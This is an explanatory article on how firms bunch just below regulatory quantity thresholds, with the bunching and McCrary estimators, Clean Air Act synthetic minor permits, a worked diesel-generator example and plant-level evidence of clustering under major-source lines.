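# Bunching below regulatory quantity thresholds: synthetic minor permits, toxic release reporting and AI compute triggers

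## Why firms settle just below a regulatory threshold, and how researchers detect it

A regulatory threshold is a quantity at which a legal duty begins to apply. Many environmental laws use them. Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory ordinarily becomes a "major source", with stricter standards and closer enforcement, once it has the potential to emit 100 tons of a pollutant in a year. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) lists similar rules in Canada, China, the European Union and South Africa. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) counts twelve jurisdictions that exempt small emitters from carbon pricing. The threshold is 5,000 tonnes a year in Beijing, 25,000 in California and 100,000 in Alberta. Tax and labour laws set thresholds for turnover and number of employees, and some recent laws on artificial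 intelligence set them for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Economists use the term "running variable" for the quantity that the law compares with the threshold. Firms can usually influence this quantity to some extent, and some keep it low enough that the law doesn't apply to them. This produces bunching, in which an unusually large number of firms are just below the threshold and unusually few are just above it.

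### Why laws exempt small quantities

An agency spends money on every firm it supervises, and a small firm may cost nearly as much to inspect as a large one. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, reduce the choice of a tax threshold, at least when firms' sizes are fixed, to a trade-off between the revenue lost by raising it and the collection costs saved. Firms have fixed costs too. A permit application or a monitoring system costs about the same for a plant of any size, so the smallest plants pay the most per unit of output.

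The remaining argument is that small firms often cause little of the harm, so exempting them leaves little of it unregulated. Oumarou finds that in California's carbon market, about four in ten firms fell below the threshold on average between 2008 and 2021, and together they produced 1.12% of emissions.

That reasoning takes each firm's size as given, but an exemption rewards staying small. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt and because the exemption draws more of the harmful activity towards them. A firm that shrinks to become exempt pollutes more per unit of output, since no rule obliges it to clean up, but it also makes fewer units. In Kaplow's model the incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak as well as too strong, and high compliance costs do not automatically justify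 a generous exemption. A cluster of firms under a threshold is evidence that they respond to it, but does not establish whether the public is worse off as a result.

### Notches, kinks and the gap above the line

How firms respond to a threshold depends on whether it is a notch, where total cost jumps, or a kink, where only the cost of each further unit changes. Pakistan's income tax in the late 2000s had unusually clear notches, because a higher tax rate applied to a person's whole income once it crossed a bracket line. For a self-employed person on 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income brought a tax bill of 12,500 rupees. An ordinary graduated income tax has kinks instead, since the higher rate applies only to income beyond the line.

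Most regulatory thresholds are notches, even where the charge itself is gradual, because crossing the line brings paperwork all at once. In Finland, firms need not pay value-added tax or file reports for it while their turnover stays below 10,000 euros (earlier 8,500), and many of them bunch just under that figure. Large changes in the tax itself did not alter the bunching, according to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary from VATT, the Finnish institute that studied it. The institute attributes the bunching to the burden of reporting and of understanding the system.

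Comparing profits shows which firms will shrink. Suppose a rule costs a plant $90,000 a year once its emissions reach 100 tons, no matter how far past 100 it goes. Without the rule, each plant's owner would expand until the last ton of emissions was barely worth producing. Cutting the first ton from that level would therefore cost almost nothing, but each further ton would cost more than the one before. Suppose the yearly loss is $400 times the square of the tons cut.

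A plant that would have emitted 105 tons then loses $10,000 by holding itself just under 100, and saves $90,000. It shrinks. So does one that would have emitted 110 tons, at a loss of $40,000. At 115 tons the loss is $90,000 and the owner has no reason to prefer either course, while a plant of 130 tons would give up $360,000 by shrinking and does better to pay for the permit. In general, if the threshold is T, the fixed cost of crossing it F, and the loss from shrinking a times the square of the tons given up, a plant that would have emitted x tons shrinks when

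a(x − T)² < F, or equivalently x < T + √(F/a).

With these figures the square root is 15 tons. Every plant that would have been between 100 and 115 tons moves down to the threshold, and no other plant has a reason to move into that range, so a gap opens just above the threshold.

A kink leaves no such gap. If a charge of $4,000 on each ton beyond 100 replaces the $90,000, every plant above the line prefers to emit 5 tons less. Plants that would have emitted between 100 and 105 tons stop at 100. A plant that would have emitted 110 tons emits 105, and one that would have emitted 115 takes its place at 110.

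Kaplow and Oumarou each derive the same sorting of firms from more general models. The least productive firms stay below the threshold without trying, firms of middling productivity stay right at it, and the most productive exceed it and bear the cost. In real distributions, the spike and the gap are less sharp. Ozaltun and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to US factories, adding random noise to each plant's target quantity, which spreads out the spike and partly fills the gap.

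### The bunching estimator

The method for measuring bunching comes from the study of taxes. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used the clustering of incomes at kinks in US tax returns to infer how strongly people respond to tax rates. The clustering was uneven, and at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, only the self-employed bunched. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, extended the method to notches with Pakistani tax records, using both the surplus of firms or people below the line and the shortage above it.

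Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis that contains a version of that work, gives the procedure in full. The researcher sorts observations into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts, leaving out a range on either side of the threshold. Extended across the omitted range, the curve supplies the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of how many observations each bin would hold if the threshold did not exist. If c is the actual count in a bin and ĉ the count on the curve, then

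- excess mass B is the sum of (c − ĉ) over the omitted bins below the threshold;
- missing mass M is the sum of (ĉ − c) over the omitted bins above it.

The lower end of the omitted range is easy to see on a graph because bunching tends to be sharp, but the upper end is hard to see because the missing observations come from a wide band that thins out gradually. Kleven and Waseem therefore start with an upper end close to the threshold and move it outwards in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass above the threshold (M) equals the excess mass below it (B).

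In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 100 tons, each bin is 5 tons wide, and the fitted curve is flat at 100 plants per bin.

| Emissions (tons a year) | Plants expected | Plants observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| 100 to 105 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 105 to 110 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 110 to 115 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The excess of 80 plants below the threshold matches the 80 missing above it. A normal bin holds 100 plants and spans 5 tons, so the excess is 0.8 of a bin, or 4 tons. This is the average response of all plants near the line, including those that did nothing. It equals the width of the strip above the threshold that would have emptied if every plant in the strip had moved and no others had, not the distance a typical mover travelled. The 80 plants that moved came from an average of about 5.6 tons above the line, taking the middle of each bin.

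The missing mass nevertheless reaches 15 tons above the line, because only some plants adjust (40% of those in the first bin, 30% in the second and 10% in the third). Some of the others may have found shrinking too expensive. Others may have faced what economists call frictions, such as not knowing about the rule or not getting round to acting on it. If no well-informed owner would choose to be in the first 5 tons above the line, the 60 plants still there are a measure of friction. Only 40% of plants respond, so dividing 4 tons by 0.4 gives the average response without friction, which is 10 tons. Kleven and Waseem treat a figure calculated this way as a lower bound, and the point where the observed and expected counts meet again, here 15 tons, as an upper bound.

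Frictions can be very large. Each Pakistani tax notch has a range of incomes just above it where a person could have more take-home pay and more leisure by earning less. Without frictions, nobody would stay in that range. Waseem reports that about 90% of the wage earners in such ranges, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, had not moved. If all the wage earners had moved, bunching among them would have been ten times as large.

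Researchers also work backward from the size of the response to the cost of the rule. For the invented plants, a researcher who knew the $400 figure could calculate the $90,000 from the 15-ton reach. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes an application to securities regulation. Some companies keep the market value of their publicly held shares under a threshold, and the more companies do so, the more costly the regulation must be.

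This last step is riskier than the count itself because researchers must estimate how many firms would otherwise have been near the threshold. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that if the underlying distribution can take any shape, researchers can learn nothing from the amount of bunching about how responsive people are to tax rates. A spike could reflect a strong response, or many people might have had that income anyway. Researchers therefore have to make some assumption about the shape, though it may not need to be very restrictive. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) apply weak assumptions to a kink in the Norwegian tax system and often get a narrow range of answers.

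### A test for a break at the line

A simpler method is to test only whether the distribution breaks at the threshold. McCrary (2007) proposed this test in a working paper, *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, but researchers usually cite the 2008 version (McCrary 2008). In McCrary's example, a doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, intending to give a drug to those in room A and a placebo to those in room B. If patients find out, they will crowd into room A.

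To run the test, the researcher draws a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, then smooths it separately on each side, giving most weight to the bins nearest the threshold. The test statistic is the log of the density just above the threshold minus the log of the density just below, which should be close to zero if nobody is sorting. In the invented case, a crude version using only the two bins next to the threshold gives ln(60/180), or about −1.1. McCrary found no break at 50% in elections to the US House of Representatives, where no one can control a vote share precisely, but a strong one in roll-call votes inside the House, where members can bargain and count votes beforehand.

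The test can miss manipulation if people move across the cutoff in both directions and the flows cancel, or if there are too few observations. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 such tests from 36 publications and found that over 44% could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff. A null result from a small sample is therefore only weak evidence that no manipulation occurred.

### Four responses that look alike

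Even a convincing spike just below a threshold has several possible explanations. A plant may have reduced its emissions by fitting a filter or running fewer hours. Its owner may have held back an expansion, or built small from the start, to stay below the threshold. McCrary gives the example of an employer who stops at 14 workers because US equal employment law applies from 15. The plant may also be emitting as much as before, with its engineers using a different estimation method that gives a lower figure. Or the plants that seem to be missing above the threshold may be running as usual and not reporting.

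Studying growth and entry requires records that follow the same plants over time. Marx (2024) notes in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* that the usual estimator discards this information, because it uses a single cross-section or pools several years as though they were one. With a panel, a researcher can see whether plants came down from above the threshold, stopped growing as they approached it, or first appeared just below it. Oumarou compares Californian emitters before and after carbon pricing and finds that the cluster disappears when the sample includes only firms that were present beforehand, which suggests that new entrants account for it.

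To distinguish a real reduction from a change in measurement, a researcher needs a second measure that the firm does not control, such as fuel deliveries or readings from a monitor in the stack. If a plant's declared emissions fall but its fuel use does not, the change may be only in the reported figures, unless the plant has installed a filter, which an inspector can check. Ozaltun and colleagues compare the emissions that US factories' permits allow with those the factories actually produce. Tax researchers can use employers' reports as the second measure. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), an earlier version of the Pakistani study, Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in wage earners' taxable income with bunching in the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real.

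Researchers can sometimes tell from the incentives alone, without a second measure, whether firms changed what they produced or only what they reported. Pakistani companies owed the greater of 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, and Waseem found a sharp cluster of companies at that rate. Below it, a company pays tax on turnover and gains nothing by overstating its costs. The return to real production hardly changes at that rate, so for production alone to explain the cluster, a 1% change in that return would have had to change output by about 133%. That response is implausibly large, so most of the cluster must have come from what companies reported on their tax returns.

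Failure to report is the hardest to detect because the firms are missing from the regulator's data. One sign is a shortfall of firms above the threshold with no matching excess below it. A procedure that widens the omitted range until the two are equal can't reveal this mismatch, because it assumes there is none. A better check is to compare the regulator's list of firms with an outside list from a business register or site survey. Plants that drop out of the records will tend to come from further above the threshold, where legitimately getting below it would cost more. A plant emitting 101 tons under a 100-ton threshold can cut a ton cheaply and has little reason to hide.

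Two features of the data can look like bunching even when no firm has responded to the rule. One is rounding. Nearly 60% of Pakistan's self-employed reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax notches were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the excess at comparable round numbers where the tax did not change. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) finds that wages cluster at round numbers even in administrative data, where faulty memory cannot be the reason. Regulators also favor round numbers, so apparent bunching at a threshold of 100 tons or 25,000 tonnes could be due to rounding.

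The other is a reporting cut-off at or near the threshold. If only firms above a certain size must file, the data will show fewer firms below that size whatever the firms are doing, and some firms may stay below it to avoid filing. In Pakistan, many wage earners with incomes under 500,000 rupees did not have to file a tax return, and there was a tax notch at the same income. A 2008 reform allowed Kleven and Waseem to separate the two effects, and the effect of the filing rule was small.

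Researchers can best guard against both errors by studying a change in the law, because firms that cluster at a round number for other reasons should stay there when the threshold moves. When Pakistan suspended its minimum tax on companies in 2008, the cluster at 1.43% almost disappeared. In other years, its excess was more than four times the height of a normal bin. In 2010 the government doubled the turnover tax rate to 1%, which raised the point where the two taxes were equal from 1.43% to 2.86%, and the cluster moved with it.

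## How a synthetic minor permit works

A firm can get below a Clean Air Act threshold without shrinking by accepting a legal limit on its emissions. This works because the Act's thresholds apply to a facility's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit in a year under its physical design and its enforceable limits. A factory that emits 40 tons of a pollutant a year can still be a major source if it could emit 100. If its owner accepts an enforceable limit of 95 tons, the factory is no longer a major source, even if its actual emissions stay at 40 tons.

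The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the Act's programmes with the states, distinguishes three kinds of facility. A major source has the potential to emit at or above a threshold. A true minor source could not reach the threshold even without a permit limit. A synthetic minor source could reach it but "has taken a restriction" that brings its potential below the threshold, according to EPA's *True Minor Source and Synthetic Minor Source Permits*. EPA's Office of Inspector General, in *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021), gives the example of a new facility that could emit 150 tons a year and accepts a limit of 95 tons.

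Synthetic minor permits are common. In 2019, EPA's compliance database listed 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major ones. The ratio of more than two to one had changed little since 2011.

### The thresholds and what lies above them

Several programmes use the words "major source", each with its own figures.

| Programme | Major at or above (tons a year) | What major status brings |
|---|---|---|
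| Title V operating permits | 100 of a regulated pollutant by default. For pollutants that form ozone: 50, 25 or 10 where ozone is "serious", "severe" or "extreme" | A single permit covering every air rule, with regular reports and yearly certification |
| New-source review in clean areas | 100 for 28 listed types of plant, 250 for all others | Best available control technology, air quality analysis, public hearing |
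| New-source review in areas that breach an air standard | 100 by default, with the same lower figures for ozone | Lowest achievable emission rate, and offsetting cuts elsewhere |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 10 of any one, or 25 of all combined | National technology standards for each industry |

A facility can be a minor source under one programme but not another. A furniture factory in a clean area that accepts a limit of 240 tons of solvent vapour is a minor source for new-source review, because its threshold there is 250 tons. It still needs a Title V permit, because the threshold for that programme is 100 tons.

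In clean areas, new-source review is called prevention of significant deterioration (PSD), and it applies before a firm starts to build. The applicant must show that the plant won't push local air pollution past set limits, and must install the best available control technology for each regulated pollutant it would emit in significant amounts. The permitting agency chooses that technology separately for each plant, weighing energy, environmental and economic effects, and applicants and opponents often dispute the choice. Stensvaag's law review article *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2008) estimates that the process can delay construction by two years or more. The applicant may need a year of air monitoring data before it applies, and the agency then has a year to decide. The required public hearing also gives opponents a basis for appeals.

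Where the air already violates a standard, the plant must instead match the lowest emission rate that comparable plants have achieved, with much less allowance for cost. Its owner must also obtain reductions from other facilities to offset the new emissions. Title V adds few emission limits. It collects a facility's existing obligations in one document, which the owner must renew every five years. The public can comment on the draft and petition EPA to object. Major sources of hazardous pollutants must meet standards that EPA derives from the best-performing plants in each industry, while a facility below the threshold is an "area source" and often faces a weaker standard or none.

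An enforcement case from 1993 illustrates what a firm can gain by avoiding PSD. Officials accused Louisiana-Pacific, which made a plywood substitute called waferboard, of escaping review at 11 plants in eight states by understating the plants' emissions. According to a newspaper report that Stensvaag recounts, its Georgia plant emitted 1,500 tons of organic chemicals a year, more than six times what the company had declared, so the declared figure must have been just under the 250-ton threshold. International Paper applied to build a similar plant in Georgia at the same time and described its pollution accurately. Louisiana-Pacific had its plant running a year before International Paper did. The government fined Louisiana-Pacific $11.1 million, which the company said would not affect its earnings.

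A synthetic minor permit gives a plant a similar head start legally, provided the plant can operate within the limit. States must still review the construction of minor sources where this is necessary to meet air quality standards, and the strictness of that review varies. The National Academies' *Econometric Analysis*, a 2006 chapter on how to measure the effects of new-source review, reports that Massachusetts, Michigan and Virginia sometimes required best available control technology in minor permits too. Firms in those states therefore save less by staying under the limit.

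### Twenty diesel generators

Suppose a site has twenty diesel generators, each of which emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides for every hour it runs. The permit writer begins with the worst case, in which all of them run all year:

- 20 generators × 30 pounds = 600 pounds an hour;
- 600 pounds × 8,760 hours = 5,256,000 pounds a year;
- 5,256,000 ÷ 2,000 pounds to the ton = 2,628 tons a year.

That would make the site a major source many times over. But few backup generators run for more than a small part of the year, and in a September 1995 memorandum EPA recommended a default of 500 hours a year for generators that run only when the normal power supply fails. At 500 hours, the site's potential to emit is 150 tons. In a clean area, this is below the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit, which applies because diesel generators are not among the 28 listed types of plant, but above the 100-ton threshold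 for a Title V permit.

To get below 100 tons, the owner needs an enforceable limit. At 600 pounds an hour, the generators would emit 100 tons (200,000 pounds) in 333 hours. Limiting each generator to 300 hours reduces the site's potential emissions to 90 tons, which makes it a synthetic minor source with some room for error. In an area with serious ozone pollution, where the threshold is 50 tons, the generators could run for no more than 166 hours. Where ozone pollution is extreme, the threshold is 10 tons and the generators could run for only 33 hours, which a power cut of a day and a half would use up.

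If each generator runs for 30 hours in an ordinary year, the site emits 9 tons with or without the permit, so the figures above are not forecasts of its emissions. Potential to emit, the running variable here, is partly a legal construction that the owner can set by choosing which limits to apply for. The programme should therefore produce a cluster of facilities with a potential to emit just under 100 tons, even if none of them pollutes less.

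### What a permit can limit

An agency can restrict a facility's emissions directly, or it can restrict the activity that causes them. An emission limit would cap the generators at 90 tons of nitrogen oxides in any 12 months. A production limit caps how much the facility makes, in this case electricity. If each generator produces 2 megawatts, a cap of 12,000 megawatt-hours a year has the same effect as 300 hours at full power for each. Operational limits cover everything else about how the plant runs, including its hours, fuel and pollution controls. If each generator burns 140 gallons an hour, a cap of 840,000 gallons a year would also hold the site to 90 tons.

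The owner could also fit catalysts that remove 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Each generator would then emit 3 pounds an hour, and even at 500 hours the site's potential emissions would be only 15 tons. The permit would have to require the owner to maintain and monitor the catalysts, because a failed catalyst can't be detected from the engine's sound or fuel use.

These limits differ in how easily an inspector can check them. The inspector can read operating hours directly from a meter and fuel use from receipts. Tons emitted are usually calculated, so the inspector has to trust the emission rate used in the calculation. EPA uses the term "practical enforceability" for what makes such checks possible. *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2025), a guide for companies by the law firm Williams Mullen, gives the example of a cap on operating hours, which needs a separate requirement to log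 the hours.

A limit of 90 tons per calendar year would let the twenty generators emit 90 tons in December and another 90 in January. Most annual limits therefore use a rolling 12-month total. At the end of each month, the operator adds that month's emissions to those of the previous eleven, and the sum must not exceed 90 tons. If the generators emit 40 tons during a January storm, the site has 50 tons left until the following January, when the 40 drop out of the sum. The rolling limit also gives an inspector twelve totals a year to check instead of one. In its 1989 guidance on limiting potential to emit, EPA preferred still shorter periods, generally a month or less, but accepted rolling annual limits for plants whose operation varies widely and unpredictably, as the operation of backup equipment does.

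If a facility breaks its limits, the state or EPA can order it to comply, fine it or take it to court. Private citizens can also sue. For some industries with many similar sites, the agency writes a general permit with one set of conditions, and each site that qualifies can operate under it without negotiating its own.

### How the courts and EPA settled what counts

Congress wrote the phrase "potential to emit" into the PSD programme in 1977 without saying whether to take pollution controls into account. EPA's first definition, in 1978, was what a plant could emit at full capacity with no control equipment. The agency left controls out because a plant whose equipment captured 90% of its pollution might otherwise fall below the threshold, switch the equipment off and emit ten times as much without anyone keeping track.

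In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, which hears most challenges to national air rules, rejected that definition. The court held that a plant's design includes its pollution controls, so EPA had to count their expected effect. It reasoned that if EPA ignored controls, every working plant of the 28 types that become major at 100 tons would reach that threshold, and Congress would have had no reason to set it. The court also noted that existing equipment could remove over 99% of particles from smoke, and that EPA's method would have classed the heating plant in a large high school as a major source.

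The ruling allowed plants to count as minor because of their controls, but EPA still worried that owners might not use the equipment. In 1980 the agency therefore adopted the definition on which today's permits are based. It defines potential to emit as a source's maximum capacity to emit under its physical and operational design. Pollution controls and restrictions on operating hours or materials count as part of that design, but the 1980 rule counted them only if they were "federally enforceable", meaning that EPA itself could enforce them.

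Stensvaag illustrates the permit's purpose with a plant that would emit 1,500 tons a year if it ran without restriction. The company calculates that it will emit only 240, because it will run eight hours a day on weekdays, make 100 widgets a day and install controls. It builds the plant without a PSD permit, then runs it around the clock at four times the planned output. EPA can go to court to hold the company to the assumptions behind the 240 tons if they are conditions in an enforceable permit. Otherwise, the Act provides no obvious way to do so.

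In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), which concerned the same waferboard company, a federal district court in Colorado held that limits on operating hours, or on the materials a plant burns or produces, reduce its potential to emit. It held that a blanket ceiling on total emissions does not, because regulators would find it almost impossible to verify compliance. This is why a synthetic minor permit that caps tons normally also caps hours, fuel or output, or requires continuous monitoring. The court also held that a company violates the PSD requirement when it starts construction, not later. Permit limits are therefore more useful to regulators, because the owner can violate them at any time while the plant is running.

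Industry groups objected more to the requirement that EPA be able to enforce the limits than to the limits themselves. In 1983 EPA proposed accepting limits that only a state could enforce, but it decided against this in 1989. It argued that some states enforced their rules poorly and were open to pressure from local industry, and that without federal enforcement firms would tend to build in the most lenient states. At the same time, it made federally enforceable limits easier to get by recognising operating permits that states issued under programmes it had approved.

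A January 1995 memorandum set out the available routes in more detail and described what makes a limit practically enforceable. The permit has to state a technically accurate limit, the equipment it covers, the period over which it applies, and the method for determining compliance, including monitoring and records. For two years, the memorandum also let states treat sources as minor without a permit limit if their actual emissions stayed under half the major-source threshold and they kept records to prove it.

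Later that year the D.C. Circuit ruled for industry in *National Mining Association v. EPA*, a case about hazardous pollutants. The judges agreed that EPA could disregard ineffective controls, but objected that under EPA's rule "even a state program of unassailable effectiveness would not qualify" unless EPA had approved it and it was part of the state's federal air quality plan. EPA had not explained why that was necessary. The court left the hazardous pollutant rule in force while EPA reconsidered it. The court later cited this decision in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1995) and *Clean Air Implementation Project v. EPA* (1996), when it struck down the same requirement in the rules for new-source review and Title V.

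EPA responded with an interim policy that, for new-source review, "federally enforceable" would mean enforceable either by EPA or, legally and practically, by a state or local agency. EPA promised new rules by the spring of 1997, but Stensvaag found that more than ten years later it had not issued them, and that the PSD regulations still contained the words the court had struck down. Many states had also copied the federal requirement into their own plans, which the rulings did not affect. Advice to companies is correspondingly cautious. Williams Mullen's 2025 guide still says that limits must be both federally and practically enforceable.

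EPA's main 2026 proposals on new-source permits would not change the definition of potential to emit. A May proposal would change several definitions, but those listed in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) concern when construction begins. A July proposal deals with public participation.

### Growing after the permit

When the owner of a synthetic minor source later wants to expand, the law treats loosening an old limit differently from adding new equipment. If the owner of the twenty generators asks for more hours, and the extra hours alone would make the site a major source under PSD, the site must go through PSD review as though it had not yet been built. This rule discourages firms from accepting a tight limit just to start construction.

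An existing minor source needs a PSD permit for an expansion only if the expansion would count as a major source by itself. In Williams Mullen's example, a facility with a limit of 190 tons adds equipment that could emit 65 more. The addition does not require PSD review, though the full 255 tons would have if the owner had proposed everything at once. Lawyers call the most extreme use of this rule "one-time doubling" because a source just under the threshold can add nearly as much again. After that it is an existing major source, and much smaller additions can require review.

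Opponents have argued that synthetic minor sources should not have this advantage, since they could have been major from the start. EPA rejected that view in September 2024, when it answered a petition about the Coolidge power station in Arizona. It said the same test applies to true and synthetic minor sources, and that a large increase in emissions does not count as loosening an old limit if it comes from new equipment. The PSD threshold therefore affects how a firm that expects to grow divides a project into stages, as well as how large it makes the first stage.

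A firm may also accept a limit it does not intend to keep, which EPA calls a sham permit. The firm builds quickly with cheaper controls, then applies for a major source permit. It may end up with weaker technology than a new plant would have needed, because retrofitting costs more. To prove a sham, regulators look at whether the plant could have been profitable at the lower output, what output the company described to its lenders, and how soon it applied for the major source permit. Penalties can date back to the start of construction.

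Regulators generally look for sham permits only after issuing them. In 2021 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard a challenge to the air permit for PolyMet's proposed mine. The challengers relied on a company report that anticipated higher output later. The court held that federal guidance did not require the state to investigate a possible sham before issuing the permit, though the state could choose to.

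### The SM-80 class

Among synthetic minor sources, EPA asks states to pay most attention to those near the major-source threshold. An SM-80 source is a synthetic minor that emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 80% of a major-source threshold. If the threshold is 100 tons, this means potential emissions of at least 80 tons but less than 100. EPA's compliance monitoring strategy recommends that states fully evaluate each SM-80 source at least once every five years and most major sources every two years. A full evaluation covers all regulated pollutants and equipment at a facility, including its records and how well its controls work. States can agree on different schedules with EPA, and the strategy sets no routine interval for fully evaluating synthetic minors below 80%.

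A 300-hour limit, which caps the twenty generators at 90 tons, would put them in the SM-80 class. A 260-hour limit would cap them at 78 tons and keep them out of it. The class therefore creates a second threshold at 80 tons, below the first but much weaker, because crossing it changes only how often an inspector is likely to visit.

An inspector who visits once every five years has to rely heavily on the permit's wording and the facility's own records to work out what happened between visits. The inspector general's 2021 audit found that many of the permits it sampled were not clear enough for that.

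### Pollution avoided or standards avoided

Whether the public gains from a synthetic minor permit depends on what the facility would have done without one. The plant in the example could emit 150 tons a year and accepts a limit of 95. If it would have emitted all 150 without regulation, the limit prevents at least 55 tons a year, and regulators can enforce that reduction for as long as the limit remains in the permit. The National Academies' chapter lists such agreements among the ways strict new-source review can reduce pollution even at firms that avoid it.

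Suppose instead that the alternative was a major source permit, and that the best available technology would have cut the plant's emissions by 80%, to 30 tons. The synthetic minor permit allows up to 95 tons, which is up to 65 tons more. Defenders of these permits tend to compare them with no limit, while critics tend to compare them with the full major-source standard, so the two sides can disagree about a plant even when they agree on the facts about it.

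A third possibility is that the firm would not have built the new plant, and might have kept an older and dirtier one running to avoid the expense and delay of major-source review. The National Academies' chapter makes the general point about new-source review that a less strict rule can lower total emissions if it leads firms to replace old equipment sooner. In that case, even 95 tons could be an improvement on what the old plant would have emitted. For backup generators that rarely run, the limit mostly reduces the emissions the owner is allowed. It rules out a bad year of 150 tons but doesn't reduce emissions in an ordinary year of 9 tons.

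Thresholds also apply to each facility separately, so they do not limit what many facilities emit together. Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption "Deal" for Data Centers* (2026) finds that Amazon's minor source permits in Northern Virginia together allow its backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, about as much as a medium-sized coal plant. Like the 90 tons in the example, this combined limit may be far above what the generators actually emit.

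The public's chance to comment is also at stake. Since 1973, federal rules have required states to publish proposed construction permits and allow 30 days for comment, for major and minor sources alike. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), the July proposal, would end that requirement for minor sources and let each state decide whether to consult the public. EPA argues that the Act requires public participation only for major sources. In the accompanying news release, EPA (2026) adds that minor sources generally have low emissions and that unnecessary notices slow permitting.

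The proposal treats true and synthetic minor sources the same way, but the argument about low emissions is stronger for true minor sources. A synthetic minor source can physically emit at major-source levels and is prevented from doing so by the terms of its permit, which outsiders might no longer see in draft. The inspector general notes that SM-80 sources in particular may be significant polluters. In August nearly 200 environmental, health and community groups asked EPA to withdraw the proposal, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026).

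*Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans* (Johansson 2026) reports that the proposal was not final as of 28 November 2026. Even if EPA adopts it, states may keep their existing comment periods, and the federal requirements will still cover limits that a state sets through a federally enforceable operating permit instead of a construction permit. A separate rule that took effect on 26 October has already narrowed later objections, because an agency reviewing a Title V permit now generally does not reopen decisions made in an earlier construction permit. Neighbours of the furniture factory with the 240-ton limit could still use the Title V process to ask whether the factory complies with that limit. But if they think it needs a PSD permit, they would generally have to say so before construction, when the state issues the minor source permit.

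## Factories clustered under the Clean Air Act's major-source lines

Ozaltun and colleagues searched permit records from nine states for the expected cluster of plants just below each major-source threshold. They describe their work as the first plant-level study of potential to emit (PTE). They report substantial bunching and conclude that many large plants shrink to avoid regulation. These results are preliminary and come from slides dated September 2025. In August 2026, Shapiro's website still listed the project as work in progress, with no paper.

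### The permit records

The records contain 426,968 yearly observations of 46,348 facilities from the 1990s to the 2020s, an average of about nine per facility. Many observations repeat an earlier one because a permit's figure stays the same until someone amends it.

Most plants emit several pollutants, so the researchers used whichever was highest relative to its own threshold. For a plant emitting 60 tons of nitrogen oxides against a threshold of 100, and 20 tons of solvent vapour against a threshold of 25, they used the solvent vapour figure. Volatile organic compounds, which include solvent vapours, account for 40% of observations, particles for 24%, nitrogen oxides for 23%, carbon monoxide for 10% and sulphur dioxide for 3%.

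The 100-ton threshold applies to 82% of the observations, a 25-ton threshold to 15% and a 10-ton threshold to 2%. The two lower thresholds are for places with severe air pollution. The same figures are also thresholds for hazardous pollutants, under a separate programme. The 10-ton observations seem to come almost entirely from the Los Angeles region, since the researchers place that threshold there and California supplies only 2% of the data.

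For each group, the researchers plotted the share of plants at every level of PTE from 0 to 150 tons. Comparing three groups helps to rule out rounding as the cause of the clusters. Engineers may like to write 25 or 100 in a permit, but a plant whose threshold is 100 tons gains nothing under these rules by stopping at 25, so a cluster at each group's own threshold is more likely to be a response to the law. The slides do not estimate excess mass. The plots stop at 150 tons, so they do not show whether plants cluster under the 250-ton threshold for new construction in clean areas.

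### Enforcement on each side of the line

Owners have a reason to stay below the line only if agencies treat plants above it differently. Ozaltun and colleagues combined eight kinds of enforcement records, including inspections, smokestack tests, compliance certifications, violations and penalties, into a single index. The index is about 0.5 standard deviations higher for major sources, a gap about half the typical spread among plants.

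Part of this gap follows from the law, which requires major sources to certify their compliance every year. Violations are harder to interpret, because agencies find more of them where they inspect more often. The gap therefore shows that major status brings closer supervision, not that major sources break more rules. It may also understate the difference between major and ordinary minor sources. The plots extend 20 tons on either side of the line, so for a 100-ton threshold the lower side runs from 80 to 100 tons, where EPA already asks states to give synthetic minor sources extra attention.

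### A model of the choice

To estimate what the threshold costs, the researchers assume that each plant's owner chooses a price for its product and a level of pollution control to maximise

profit = pq − wn − τP − F,

where the owner pays F only if P is above the threshold. Here p is the product's price, q the quantity sold, w the wage, n the number of workers and P the plant's PTE. F is the fixed cost of being a major source. The pollution price, τ, is what each ton of PTE costs the owner, and it is higher for major sources. It is not a tax that anyone collects. It stands for everything that makes another ton expensive, such as stricter standards and the purchase of offsets.

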